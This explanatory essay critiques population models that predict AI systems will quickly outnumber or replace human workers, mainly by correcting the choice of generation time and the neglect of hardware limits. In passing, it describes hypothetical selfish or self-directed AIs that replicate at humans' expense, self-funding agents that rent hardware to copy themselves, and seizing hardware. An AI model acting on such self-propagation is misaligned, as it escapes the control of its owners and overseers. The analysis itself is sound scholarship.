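# Parameter choices that make AI population models predict replacement too fast

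## How a population model produces a replacement date

A population model is a set of equations for how the size of a group changes over time. Ecologists use these models to forecast fish stocks and the spread of invasive species, and evolutionary biologists use them to calculate how fast one variant of an organism displaces another. The same equations apply to anything that multiplies, so writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed them to ask how soon AI systems might outnumber or displace human workers. The equations are short and fairly uncontroversial, but it is hard to decide which facts about AI should stand in for quantities that biologists defined for living things, and the predicted date depends heavily on those decisions.

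An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with the hardware it occupies. Instances differ in speed and quality, so comparing them with people requires another unit, the *worker-equivalent*. One worker-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one human worker in the same time, on tasks AI can already do. The *parity time* is the time until there are as many AI worker-equivalents as human workers.

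### Growth rate and generation time

A population grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at $N(0)$, its size after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = N(0)\,e^{gt}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate: the proportional increase per year, after losses, in continuous compounding. In an animal population the losses are deaths. In an AI population they are the instances that somebody switches off. The time the population takes to double is $\ln(2)/g$, or about $0.69/g$.

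The world's labour force is an example of slow growth. Gresser (2023), in *PPI’s Trade Fact of the Week*, cites International Labour Organization estimates of 2.752 billion people in 2000 and 3.602 billion in 2023. The growth rate is $\ln(3.602/2.752)/23$, or about 1.2% a year, which would double the labour force in roughly 59 years.

Biologists usually want to know where a growth rate comes from, and they trace it to two quantities. One is $R$, the average number of offspring per parent, counting only those that survive to reproduce in their turn. The other is the generation time $T$, the average time from the start of a parent to the start of its offspring, including everything that has to happen before the offspring can reproduce. After one generation the population is $R$ times its former size. After $t/T$ generations it is $R^{t/T}$ times its former size, which is the same as $e^{(\ln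 R/T)\,t}$. Comparing this with the growth equation gives

$$g \approx \frac{\ln(R)}{T}$$

The relation is exact if every parent has all its offspring at the same age. Real parents have offspring over a span of years, so $T$ is an average and the relation is approximate. In a species with two sexes, demographers count daughters per mother. Suppose mothers have an average of 1.4 daughters who go on to have children, and are 28 on average when those daughters are born. The growth rate is then $\ln(1.4)/28$, again about 1.2% a year.

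$R$ and $T$ are easier to work out for things that multiply by copying. A bacterium divides into two, so $R$ is 2 and $T$ is the time between divisions. An AI instance that starts a copy of itself and keeps running fits the same pattern if we count the original as one of its own two successors.

Halving the generation time $T$ always doubles the growth rate, because $T$ is in the formula's denominator. $R$ is inside a logarithm, so its effect fades as it gets larger. Going from 2 offspring to 4 doubles the growth rate, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only 15%. A population with a modest number of offspring and a very short generation time will therefore outgrow one with a huge number of offspring and a long generation time. This is why the predicted replacement date depends so heavily on the generation time a modeller assumes for an AI.

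### The time to close a gap

Now take two populations, $A$ for AI worker-equivalents and $H$ for human workers, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Dividing one growth equation by the other gives

$$\frac{A(t)}{H(t)} = \frac{A(0)}{H(0)}\,e^{(g_A - g_H)\,t}$$

and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{A(t)}{H(t)} = \ln\frac{A(0)}{H(0)} + (g_A - g_H)\,t$$

The logarithm of the ratio changes at a constant speed, and that speed is the difference between the two growth rates. Call it the *demographic advantage*. If humans start out $F$ times as numerous as AI worker-equivalents, the ratio has to climb by a factor of $F$ before the two are equal, so the parity time is

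$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(F)}{g_A - g_H}$$

Most back-of-the-envelope replacement dates come from this equation alone. It works only if $g_A$ exceeds $g_H$ (otherwise the gap never closes) and both rates stay constant until parity.

The wait until replacement depends on the logarithm of the starting gap. If the gap is ten times wider than the modeller thought, the smaller population needs 3.3 more doublings relative to the larger one, whether the gap was 50 or 50 million to begin with. The wait is also inversely proportional to the demographic advantage, so it is twice as long if the advantage is half what the modeller thought, and a thousand times as long if the advantage is a thousandth. A modeller can therefore be quite careless about how many AI workers exist today and still get roughly the right answer, but any error in the growth rates directly affects the date.

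### Outnumbering is not yet replacement

In the parity formula, the human and AI populations grow independently, so $A$ can pass $H$ without anyone losing a job. Bacteria vastly outnumber people and have not replaced them. One population's growth shrinks another only if both need the same resource and there isn't enough of it for both.

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked separately in the 1920s, gave ecologists the standard way of writing this down. Applied to workers, their competition equations are

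$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + \alpha A}{K_H}\right), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = r_A A\left(1 - \frac{A + \beta H}{K_A}\right)$$

Here $r_H$ is the rate at which the human workforce grows when there is plenty of room, and $K_H$ is its carrying capacity, the number of workers that the limiting resource supports when no AI draws on it. The symbols $r_A$ and $K_A$ have the same meanings for AI. The new element is $\alpha$, the *competition coefficient*. It measures how much of the humans' limiting resource one AI worker-equivalent takes up, in units of what one human takes up. ($\beta$ measures the reverse effect, of humans on AIs.)

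For workers, the most obvious limiting resource is paid work. If each AI worker-equivalent fills a position that a person would otherwise hold, $\alpha$ is 1. If AIs do only work that nobody would have paid a human to do, $\alpha$ is 0. If AIs make human labour more valuable, so that employers want more of it, $\alpha$ is negative and the relation is no longer competition.

Setting human growth to zero shows what these values mean. The human workforce settles at

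$$H = K_H - \alpha A$$

Suppose the carrying capacity is 3.5 billion workers and the number of AI worker-equivalents has just reached 3.5 billion and stays there. The human workforce then declines toward zero if $\alpha$ is 1, settles at 3.15 billion (a loss of 350 million) if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and stays where it was if $\alpha$ is 0, even though the parity date is the same in all three cases.

In the full two-population system, AIs drive the human workforce to zero from any starting numbers if two conditions hold. AIs at their ceiling must use up everything the humans need ($\alpha K_A > K_H$), and humans at their ceiling must be unable to keep the AIs out ($K_A > \beta K_H$). Neither condition contains a growth rate. If $\alpha$ is near zero, the AI population can grow at any rate and will outnumber the human workforce without displacing it.

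The equations assume that $K_H$ is fixed. For workers, this means assuming a fixed amount of paid work in the world, which economists call the lump of labour and mostly reject. A more careful model would let $K_H$ rise as the economy grows. That would change how many human workers remain at the end, but a parity date still wouldn't imply a replacement date without a value for $\alpha$.

### From a verbal argument to a demand for a model

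The evolutionary argument that AIs will displace people became widely known through *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a paper by the director of the Center for AI Safety that contains almost no mathematics. It starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate more than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three, because they will differ in goals and planning ability, developers will build new systems out of old ones, and customers and rival firms will copy whatever works best.

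The pressure comes from competition between companies. Those that hand more of their work to AI, with less checking, outcompete those that hold back, and the AIs that spread fastest will be those with the fewest scruples. Hendrycks calls these AIs "selfish", meaning that they propagate their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often counts. He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish and that humans risk ending up as "a displaced, second-class species". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, drawing heavily on Hendrycks's paper, and treats the continuing automation of work as a sign that AIs are fitter than humans.

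Hendrycks rightly points out that evolution depends on the number of generations that pass, not the number of years. A human generation takes decades, while several AI generations could fit into minutes, so millions or billions might pass in one human lifetime. In a lifetime of 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a magazine version of the argument, compares AIs to fruit flies. Biologists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fast-breeding species like these in fewer than ten generations, and AIs could adapt even faster.

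All of this concerns how quickly the *traits* of AIs might change. A generation in this sense is a round of modification and selection, and Hendrycks says explicitly that it doesn't require reproduction, only that each version resemble the one before. A lab could go through a thousand such rounds without any change in the number of running instances. In informal discussion, though, the argument tends to become a claim about population size, that because AIs reproduce in minutes and people take decades, AIs will soon outnumber people. This claim takes a generation time from an argument about adaptation and uses it as the $T$ in a growth formula, where it means something else. Hendrycks encourages the confusion a little by comparing an AI's ability to multiply itself "perfectly without limit" with the nine months and roughly 20 years it takes to produce a functioning human adult.

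The economist Tyler Cowen answered in April 2023 with a blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He did not see why Hendrycks, to whom he attributes a probability of doom above 80%, put so much weight on a string of verbal arguments. Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model before reaching such an extreme conclusion, since evolutionary biology and economics have many of them. He named two things that any such model should contain.

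Cowen pointed first to human choice. At least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. That might still select for ruthlessness in some uses, but most people don't want a ruthless assistant. He also pointed to contracts. Economists have a theory of how a principal can get good work from an agent whose interests differ from the principal's, and Cowen thought humans could apply it to AIs for some time. If the AIs are indifferent to risk, humans might get the best result possible. If the AIs are averse to risk, they will shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work under many conditions. If they shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them.

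Cowen asked which kinds of AI will spread and did not ask for a date, but both of his points bear on the growth formula. An animal's $R$ depends on its own fertility and survival, whereas an AI's $R$, as long as people own the hardware and pay the bills, is the number of copies they decide to run. It can fall to 1 or below when they lose interest, however easy copying is. Formal models now exist, including those by Lo and Zhao and by Crawley and Tanaka. The informal headcount claim is simple enough to compute directly.

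### Seven million against 3.5 billion

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*). It reached this figure by comparing the text that AI models process in a day with the amount a human worker gets through. The figure counts worker-equivalents in the sense defined above, since it covers only the tasks that AI could already perform. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative and gives a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

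On the human side, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports the ILO's projection for 2026 of 186 million unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 4.9%. These figures imply a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have work. Using 3.5 billion instead simplifies the arithmetic by making the gap $F$ exactly 500. The ILO's figures would make it about 515, but the difference is negligible after taking the logarithm.

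Now suppose that AI worker-equivalents double every ten minutes. Ten minutes is a conservative reading of "minutes", and it falls well inside the range that Hendrycks's millions or billions of generations per lifetime would imply. Closing a 500-fold gap takes $\log_2(500)$ doublings, which is 8.97, so

$$t^{*} = 8.97 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 90 \text{ minutes}$$

The model predicts that there will be as many AI workers as human workers in an hour and a half. Human growth is too slow to matter over that time. Gresser estimates that the world's labour force grows by 37 million people a year, which is about 6,300 in 90 minutes. In the parity formula, $g_H$ is about 0.01 per year and $g_A$ is about 36,000 per year. If the doubling continued for a full day, there would be some $10^{50}$ AI workers, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

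One might suspect the estimate of 7 million, given how wide its interval is. But the starting number is not where the trouble lies, as the logarithm makes clear:

| AI worker-equivalents at the start | Gap to 3.5 billion | Doublings needed | Parity time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 8,750 | 13.1 | 131 minutes |
| 7 million | 500 | 9.0 | 90 minutes |
| 300 million | 11.7 | 3.5 | 35 minutes |

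The number of AI workers differs by a factor of 750 between the top and bottom rows, but the predicted time differs by less than a factor of 4. Newer data don't change this much. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a report from 2 October 2026 which finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each counted as one worker-equivalent (a generous simplification, as an agent might do more or less than a person), the predicted time to parity would be 44 to 67 minutes. The same report puts the number in the billions for efficient open models. On that count, AIs could reach rough parity with human workers on hardware shipped by the end of 2027, without a self-copying population, which is a good reason to keep $\alpha$ in mind. Epoch AI's original estimate came with a similar warning that 7 million digital workers does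 not mean 7 million jobs are about to disappear, because AIs can't yet do everything those jobs involve.

So the absurdly early date must come from the growth rate or from the definition of the population that is growing. Four parameter choices produce it.

The calculation uses a *copying time* of ten minutes as the generation time $T$. Copying time is the time needed to duplicate a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and start the copy on hardware that is already available.

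The calculation leaves out compute, meaning the processing hardware and the time on it needed to run a model. $R$ stays at 2 through all nine doublings, as if hardware for the last 1.75 billion worker-equivalents were as easy to supply as hardware for the first 7 million. This is equivalent to making $K_A$ infinite in the Lotka–Volterra equations. Reading Hendrycks's phrase "without limit" as a statement about headcount has the same effect.

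Someone must also want each new copy as soon as it exists. The usual support for this is that AIs beat people on tests or think faster. Hendrycks, for example, says microprocessors are a million to a billion times faster than neurons. The modeller treats a measured advantage as if it were a growth advantage, assuming that the more AIs outperform people on a benchmark, the more copies will be put to work.

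Finally, the calculation treats the number of copies as the number of workers. This assumes that 500 times as many copies do 500 times as much work, so no work is lost to coordination. Hendrycks suggests something close to this when he contrasts the 100 to 200 social relationships a human brain can sustain with the thousands or millions an AI might maintain with other AIs.

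## Using copying time as generation time

The 90-minute prediction uses a ten-minute copying time as the generation time $T$, although copying is only a small part of the interval between a parent's start and its offspring's start. Copying time is comparable to the duration of a human birth, which is some hours. Using those hours as $T$ would wrongly imply that the human population could double overnight.

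### The steps of an AI generation

For an AI population to keep growing, each new copy has to go through a cycle of five steps:

1. Obtain hardware, by buying it, renting it or taking it over.
2. Load the model's weights onto that hardware.
3. Start work, which requires software that is ready to run and tasks for it to do.
4. Earn resources, or receive an allotment from an owner.
5. Accumulate enough of those resources to pay for the next copy.

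Copying time covers only the second step and the beginning of the third, whereas generation time is the length of the whole cycle. Some steps may overlap, but the cycle cannot be shorter than its longest step.

The cycle is easiest to see in an AI that pays its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether such systems are technically feasible, describes an agent that earns money online, keeps it in a cryptocurrency wallet and spends it on computing and storage. The agent reproduces by renting more capacity and installing a copy of itself there, which it can do only when its savings exceed a "replication budget".

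Suppose the agent rents its hardware for \$2 an hour and earns \$2.20, so it saves 20 cents an hour. If a new copy needs a week's rent in hand before it can support itself, the agent must save \$336, which takes 1,680 hours, or 70 days. If loading and starting the copy takes five minutes, that is about one part in 20,000 of the generation time. Making copying instantaneous would save only those five minutes, whereas raising the agent's earnings to \$2.40 an hour would cut the generation time to 35 days.

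Most AI instances belong to companies, so they don't have to save up for their own hardware. The company pools its revenue with its investors' money, orders hardware and decides how many copies of which model to run on it. It makes these decisions over a product cycle lasting months, in which it trains and releases a model, sees how much customers use it and budgets for the next one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) also defines a cycle as a complete attempt to add a working unit, so copying weights does not by itself increase the population.

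### How long copying takes

Engineers have measured copying time carefully because customers have to wait for it. Many cloud platforms shut a model down when requests stop and start it again when a new one arrives. The delay while the model starts is called a *cold start*.

Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, timed cold starts in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. A model with 3 billion parameters, or weights, took 20.3 seconds to start. vLLM first imports its software libraries and sets up its processes, then loads the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and then the weights. Next it compiles the model into efficient code, calculates how much memory is left for requests, and records sequences of operations to replay quickly. The time to load the weights rose in direct proportion to the model's size, but even the weights of a 16-billion-parameter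 model loaded from main memory in just under five seconds.

Bigger models and slower storage make the wait longer:

| Model | Full start-up | Loading the weights | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 20 s | about 1 s | Kabakibo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74 s | 6.9 s | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 107 s | most of a 58 s stage | Yuan and colleagues |
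| Around 70 billion | about 160 s | not separated | Yuan and colleagues |
| Over 400 billion | about 300 s | not separated | Yuan and colleagues |

The results for the larger models come from *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026), and the 7-billion-parameter result comes from *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues found that loading weights took only 5–11% of the start-up time for the six models they tested. The share was much larger for Yuan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, probably because the model was bigger and they used a less specialised loader. The longest start-up in the table is five minutes, so ten minutes is a generous allowance for copying. The 90-minute prediction would be wrong even if the modeller had measured copying time perfectly.

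Copying is also getting faster. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model to several groups of processors in the same rack in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for the existing method. They stored the weights in one continuous block of memory so the machines could move them in bulk, and had each machine pass data to the next as it received it.

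A modeller who uses loading time as the generation time $T$ would have to conclude that this improvement makes the population grow faster. The nine doublings to parity take 13 minutes when $T$ is 87 seconds and about three seconds when $T$ is 0.32 seconds. But the improvement is in software for moving data around a rack, and it doesn't increase the number of racks.

Some of the fastest transfers add no copies. In reinforcement learning, a lab trains a model on one set of processors while running it on another set to produce new attempts at a task. After each training step, the lab sends the updated weights from the first set to the second. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports a transfer time of 1.3 seconds for models of up to a trillion parameters, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports 7.2 seconds for a model of that size, down from 53. Each transfer overwrites the old version, so the number of running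 instances stays the same even though the model changes every few seconds or minutes.

Cold-start platforms start and stop copies all day, using the same processors to serve one model after another. A platform might start a thousand copies of a popular model in a day and shut down a thousand, which makes the model's $R$ equal to 1 and its growth rate zero.

### Bacteria in the laboratory and in nature

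Biologists face the same gap between how fast an organism can copy itself and how fast it actually does. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a laboratory culture with plenty of oxygen and nutrients. At that rate, one cell would have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ descendants after a day. In the gut, the bacterium has little oxygen and is probably close to starvation much of the time.

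Nobody can easily watch bacteria divide in their natural surroundings, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, used mutations as a clock. Laboratory experiments give the number of mutations per generation, $u_g$. Comparing bacteria collected in different years gives the number that build up per year in the wild, $u_y$. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the time between divisions in hours is

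$$8760 \times \frac{u_g}{u_y}$$

For *E. coli*, the two rates are $2.54 \times 10^{-10}$ and $1.44 \times 10^{-7}$ per site in the genome. That works out at about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours, which is 45 times slower than in the laboratory. They could make the same calculation for four other species:

| Species | Laboratory | Wild | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours | 45 |
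| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours | 50 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours | 4.7 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours | 4.6 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.7 |

The estimates are rough. The standard error for *E. coli* is 7.7 hours, about half the estimate. The method assumes that bacteria mutate as often per division in the wild as in the laboratory, but stress probably makes wild bacteria mutate more, in which case they divide even more slowly than the table shows. But natural selection also removes harmful mutations before researchers can count them, which Gibson and colleagues think makes their times about 37% too long.

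Other studies give similar estimates. *Rapid cell division of Staphylococcus aureus during colonization of the human nose* puts that species' generation time at 73 to 115 minutes, close to or somewhat below the figure in the table. An older estimate for wild *E. coli*, cited in *Short-term genome evolution of Listeria monocytogenes in a non-controlled environment*, is about 200 generations a year, or one every 44 hours.

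The ratios range from 1.7 to 50, so no standard factor converts a laboratory rate into a natural one, and modellers have none to borrow for AI. The reason for the gap is more useful. A starving *E. coli* cell still has the machinery to divide in 20 minutes, but it can't divide until it gets food.

Even the 15-hour "doubling time" is not a growth rate, because Gibson and colleagues' method counts divisions and ignores deaths. If the number of *E. coli* in a person's gut is steady from month to month, then on average one cell dies or leaves for every cell that divides. In that case $R$ is 1 and $\ln(R)$ is zero, so the growth rate is zero for any $T$.

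### A half-year advantage applied every ten minutes

Using copying time as generation time causes the largest errors when the modeller has measured an advantage over one period and applies it over another. Suppose AI worker-equivalents double relative to human workers in every half-year product cycle. The demographic advantage is then $\ln(2)/0.5$, or 1.39 per year, and closing the 500-fold gap takes about nine cycles, or 4.5 years. If the modeller calls the cycle a "generation", reads elsewhere that AI generations take minutes, and applies the same doubling every ten minutes, the predicted time falls to 90 minutes.

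The general case is just as simple. Let $\sigma$ be the relative advantage per cycle, in logarithms, and let $T$ be the length of the cycle in years. The demographic advantage is $\sigma/T$, so the parity time is

$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(F)}{\sigma/T} = \frac{T\,\ln(F)}{\sigma}$$

If the modeller uses a wrong cycle length $T'$, the correct parity time is $T/T'$ times the predicted one. This ratio is the *inflation factor*. Half a year contains 26,280 intervals of ten minutes, so the inflation factor here is about 26,000. It would be about 13,000 with a three-month cycle and about 53,000 with a one-year cycle.

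The inflation factor does not depend on the size of the gap or the advantage. If the relative advantage were only 5% per cycle, parity would take 127 cycles, which is 64 years if each cycle takes half a year and 21 hours if each takes ten minutes. Using a cautious estimate of the advantage therefore does not correct the mistake.

### What Lo and Zhao count as a generation

The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao avoid this mistake in one of the few formal models of humans and AIs evolving together. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they take to last between three months and a year. With human generations of 25 to 30 years, between 25 and 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. (Hendrycks's millions or billions per lifetime count something much shorter.)

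They ask whether natural selection would favour AIs that benefit people. In their model, an *instance* is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a *lineage* is a set of instances with the same inherited policy. In each generation, an instance either spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to humans (the aligned action) or puts everything into its own replication (the self-directed action). A lineage's type, $f$, is the share of its instances that take the aligned action.

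Helping people is costly, so selection would eliminate it if nothing else happened. But in each generation there is a probability $p$ of a shock, such as a fault in shared weights or a power failure, that hits every instance at once. After a shock, people restore some of the instances, and they favour those that have been helpful. In the simplest version, people recognise helpful instances perfectly and AIs can't restore themselves. A lineage of type $f$ then multiplies by $f h$ after a shock, where $h$ measures people's capacity to restore, and by $m(1 - cf)$ in a normal generation, where $m$ is the number of successors a self-directed instance can fund. Its average growth rate per generation is

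$$I(f) = p \ln(f h) + (1-p)\ln\big(m(1 - cf)\big)$$

This is highest when $f = p/c$ (or 1, if $p$ is greater than $c$). With a 5% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping, the best type is half aligned. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out.

Lo and Zhao then ask how long the best type takes to prevail. Suppose it begins with $z_0$ times the population of a rival type, where $z_0$ is less than 1. They prove that the expected number of generations before it overtakes the rival is at least

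$$\frac{\ln(1/z_0)}{I(f^{*}) - I(f)}$$

where $f^{*}$ is the best type and $f$ is the rival. This has the same form as the parity formula, but it is a lower bound because the ratio of the two populations moves in jumps, one per generation. When the best type finally takes the lead it usually overshoots, so on average it has covered more than the original gap.

Differences between growth rates can be very small. With a 5% shock probability and a 10% cost again, the best type, 0.5, does better than a rival of 0.25 after shocks and worse the rest of the time, for a net advantage of about 0.01 per generation. If it starts out a hundredth as common as the rival, the bound is $\ln(100)/0.01$, or about 460 generations. That is 230 years if a generation lasts half a year, but a little over three days if it lasts ten minutes.

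Lo and Zhao's simulations give similar numbers. They started with 101 types, from fully self-directed to fully aligned, and let people penalise self-directed behaviour and reward helpfulness for 40 generations. Then they removed the penalties and rewards and tracked the mix of types over 500 random sequences of shocks. In three versions with different costs and shock rates, the average type took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the one that selection favoured. Lo and Zhao assume 50 AI generations per human generation, which makes this 12 to 45 human generations. If each AI generation took ten minutes, the adjustment would take 4 to 15 days.

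That conversion would make the model's other parameters nonsensical, since they are also rates per generation. Lo and Zhao warn in a footnote that $p$ and $c$ are per-cycle quantities, and that a limit they derive from the ratio of the two depends on the definition of a generation. Several of their examples use a 2% chance of a shock per generation. At that rate, a failure that hits every instance happens about once in 25 years if a generation lasts half a year, but about three times a day if it lasts ten minutes.

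Even with the right generation time, the 600 to 2,200 generations are not a forecast of when AIs will outnumber people. They describe a shift among types of AI, and the shift could take place while the total number of instances rises, falls or stays the same. Lo and Zhao treat the race between AIs and humans as a separate matter. Several of their results assume that AIs can outgrow humans without human help:

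$$M\gamma_A > \gamma_H$$

Here $M$ is the number of AI generations per human generation, $\gamma_A$ is the growth rate per AI generation of a self-directed lineage that nobody restores, and $\gamma_H$ is human growth per human generation without AI. They assume this condition and don't estimate whether or when it will hold.

The condition is sensitive to the choice of generation time, though. If the human population grew as fast as the labour force has, about 1.2% a year, $\gamma_H$ would be roughly 0.3 over 25 years. With $M$ at 50, AIs would have to grow by at least 0.6% per generation to meet the condition. With ten-minute generations, $M$ would be 1.3 million and almost any growth would be enough. But if AIs can't recover from shocks by themselves, the condition fails at every value of $M$, because the lineage ends the first time people decline to repair the damage from a shock.

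Copying doesn't change the mix of types either. If every instance in a population makes one identical copy of itself, the population doubles and the proportions of the types stay the same. Lo and Zhao note that selection cannot produce the best type if that type is absent at the start, so somebody or something has to introduce new variants, which a ten-minute copy does not do.

Lo and Zhao (2026) make a better argument for fast evolution in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which compares selection alone with two other ways of adapting. In one, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the other, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best type starts out rare. Learning removes that obstacle, and searching among variants speeds up adaptation further, provided that learning works well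 enough. An AI population that improves in these ways could need far fewer than 600 generations.

Those generations might also be short. As an example of such a search, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 agents working in parallel had found a proposed solution to a famous fluid-flow problem in 88 hours. The agents tried different approaches and built on the promising ones, so many rounds of variation and selection could have fitted into that time. This supports Hendrycks's point about how quickly traits could change, but a round of search can produce a better method without replacing any of the 10,000 agents.

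### When copying time is the right rate

Copying time does control how fast an AI population grows in one situation, when somebody already holds idle hardware. The first step of the cycle is then complete, and nobody has to earn the money for the next copy. Only loading and starting remain. A cloud company that sees a surge of requests can put its spare processors to work within minutes, and Zhu and colleagues designed their system for cases like this. Copying time is therefore the right parameter for estimating how many instances could be running by this evening.

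The growth ends when the hardware is full. Let $K(t)$ be the number of worker-equivalents that the available hardware can run at time $t$, and let $T_c$ be the copying time. If every running instance keeps making copies, the population is

$$A(t) = \min\left(A(0)\,2^{t/T_c},\; K(t)\right)$$

The first term overtakes the second within minutes or hours. From then on, $A$ equals $K$, and the AI population grows at the same rate as the hardware. Halving $T_c$ makes the population reach the limit sooner but has no effect afterwards.

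Using copying time as generation time treats copying as more like breeding than it is. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates *replicative* growth, in which existing members of a population help make new ones, from *direct* growth, in which the rate of production doesn't depend on how many already exist. A generation time is meaningful only for replicative growth. When a company fills an idle data centre, its scheduling software starts as many copies as there are free machines, all at about the same time. Zhu and colleagues' system, for instance, takes about 0.32 seconds to fill a set of machines in a rack, almost regardless of how many there are. The number of instances therefore jumps once, from the number now running to the number the hardware can hold, instead of doubling repeatedly.

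The jump can still bring parity closer. If the available hardware could run $J$ times as many worker-equivalents as are running now, the gap shrinks from $F$ to $F/J$ in a few minutes, and the rest of the wait depends on the growth rate of the hardware, $g_K$:

$$t^{*} \approx \frac{\ln(F/J)}{g_K - g_H}$$

Variation in demand for AI gives an idea of how large $J$ could be. Kabakibo and colleagues examined records of requests from several large computing services and found that the busiest periods had between 2 and 20 times the average traffic. A company that owned enough hardware for its peak would have room for a jump of about that size when demand was average. If hardware capacity doubled every half year, to take an illustrative rate, a twofold jump would bring parity forward from 4.5 years to 4, and a twentyfold jump would bring it forward to 2.3. These changes are substantial but far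 smaller than the factor of 26,000. To reach parity by copying alone, the owners of the hardware would need 499 idle machines for every one in use.

In the 500-fold example, the population cannot jump any further, because Epoch AI's figure of 7 million is already based on every machine being full. The first ten-minute doubling would need hardware for another 7 million.

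## Treating compute as free

Running another 7 million worker-equivalents would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Epoch AI believed OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for AI hardware.) AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to a guide listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If an H100-equivalent costs \$40,000, including its share of the server and the building, the first ten-minute doubling costs about \$19 billion and the next one twice that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the 90-minute prediction, the AI population would need all of them after 54 minutes.

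### The limit that hardware sets

Let $C$ be the compute available for running AI, in H100-equivalents, and let $q$ be the compute that one worker-equivalent occupies. The AI population cannot exceed the first divided by the second:

$$A(t) \le \frac{C(t)}{q(t)}$$

When the hardware is full, the two sides are equal. Taking logarithms and then rates of change gives

$$g_A = g_C + g_E$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of compute and $g_E$ is the growth rate of running efficiency, meaning the amount of work that a unit of compute can do. Efficiency rises whenever $q$ falls. In yearly multiples, the two terms multiply instead of adding. If the hardware triples in a year and each chip does twice as much work as before, the population can grow sixfold.

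Copying time does not appear in the equation because it affects only the one-off jump to capacity. The sum of the two rates is an upper limit on the population's growth rate, and growth will be slower if customers don't want that many instances.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 7 million

Epoch AI counted the work of both AIs and people in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It estimated the daily output of OpenAI's models in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Chips running a language model fall far short of their theoretical speed, and Epoch AI assumed they reach 5% to 30% of it. At that speed, OpenAI's chips perform about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a day. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it activates. Epoch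 AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, activates 50 to 300 billion parameters, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. The hardware could therefore produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch AI added a quarter for software that calls the model directly. The total of 20 trillion is well inside the range from the hardware calculation. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

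Human token use is harder to estimate, because people think far more words than they say or write. Epoch AI took a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but this assumes that a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. An eight-hour day would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would match that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

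Neither conversion suits every kind of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thinking. Combining the two gave the median of 7 million and its very wide interval. Another common method is to compare the hardware with the human brain. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, OpenAI's $10^{25}$ operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers.

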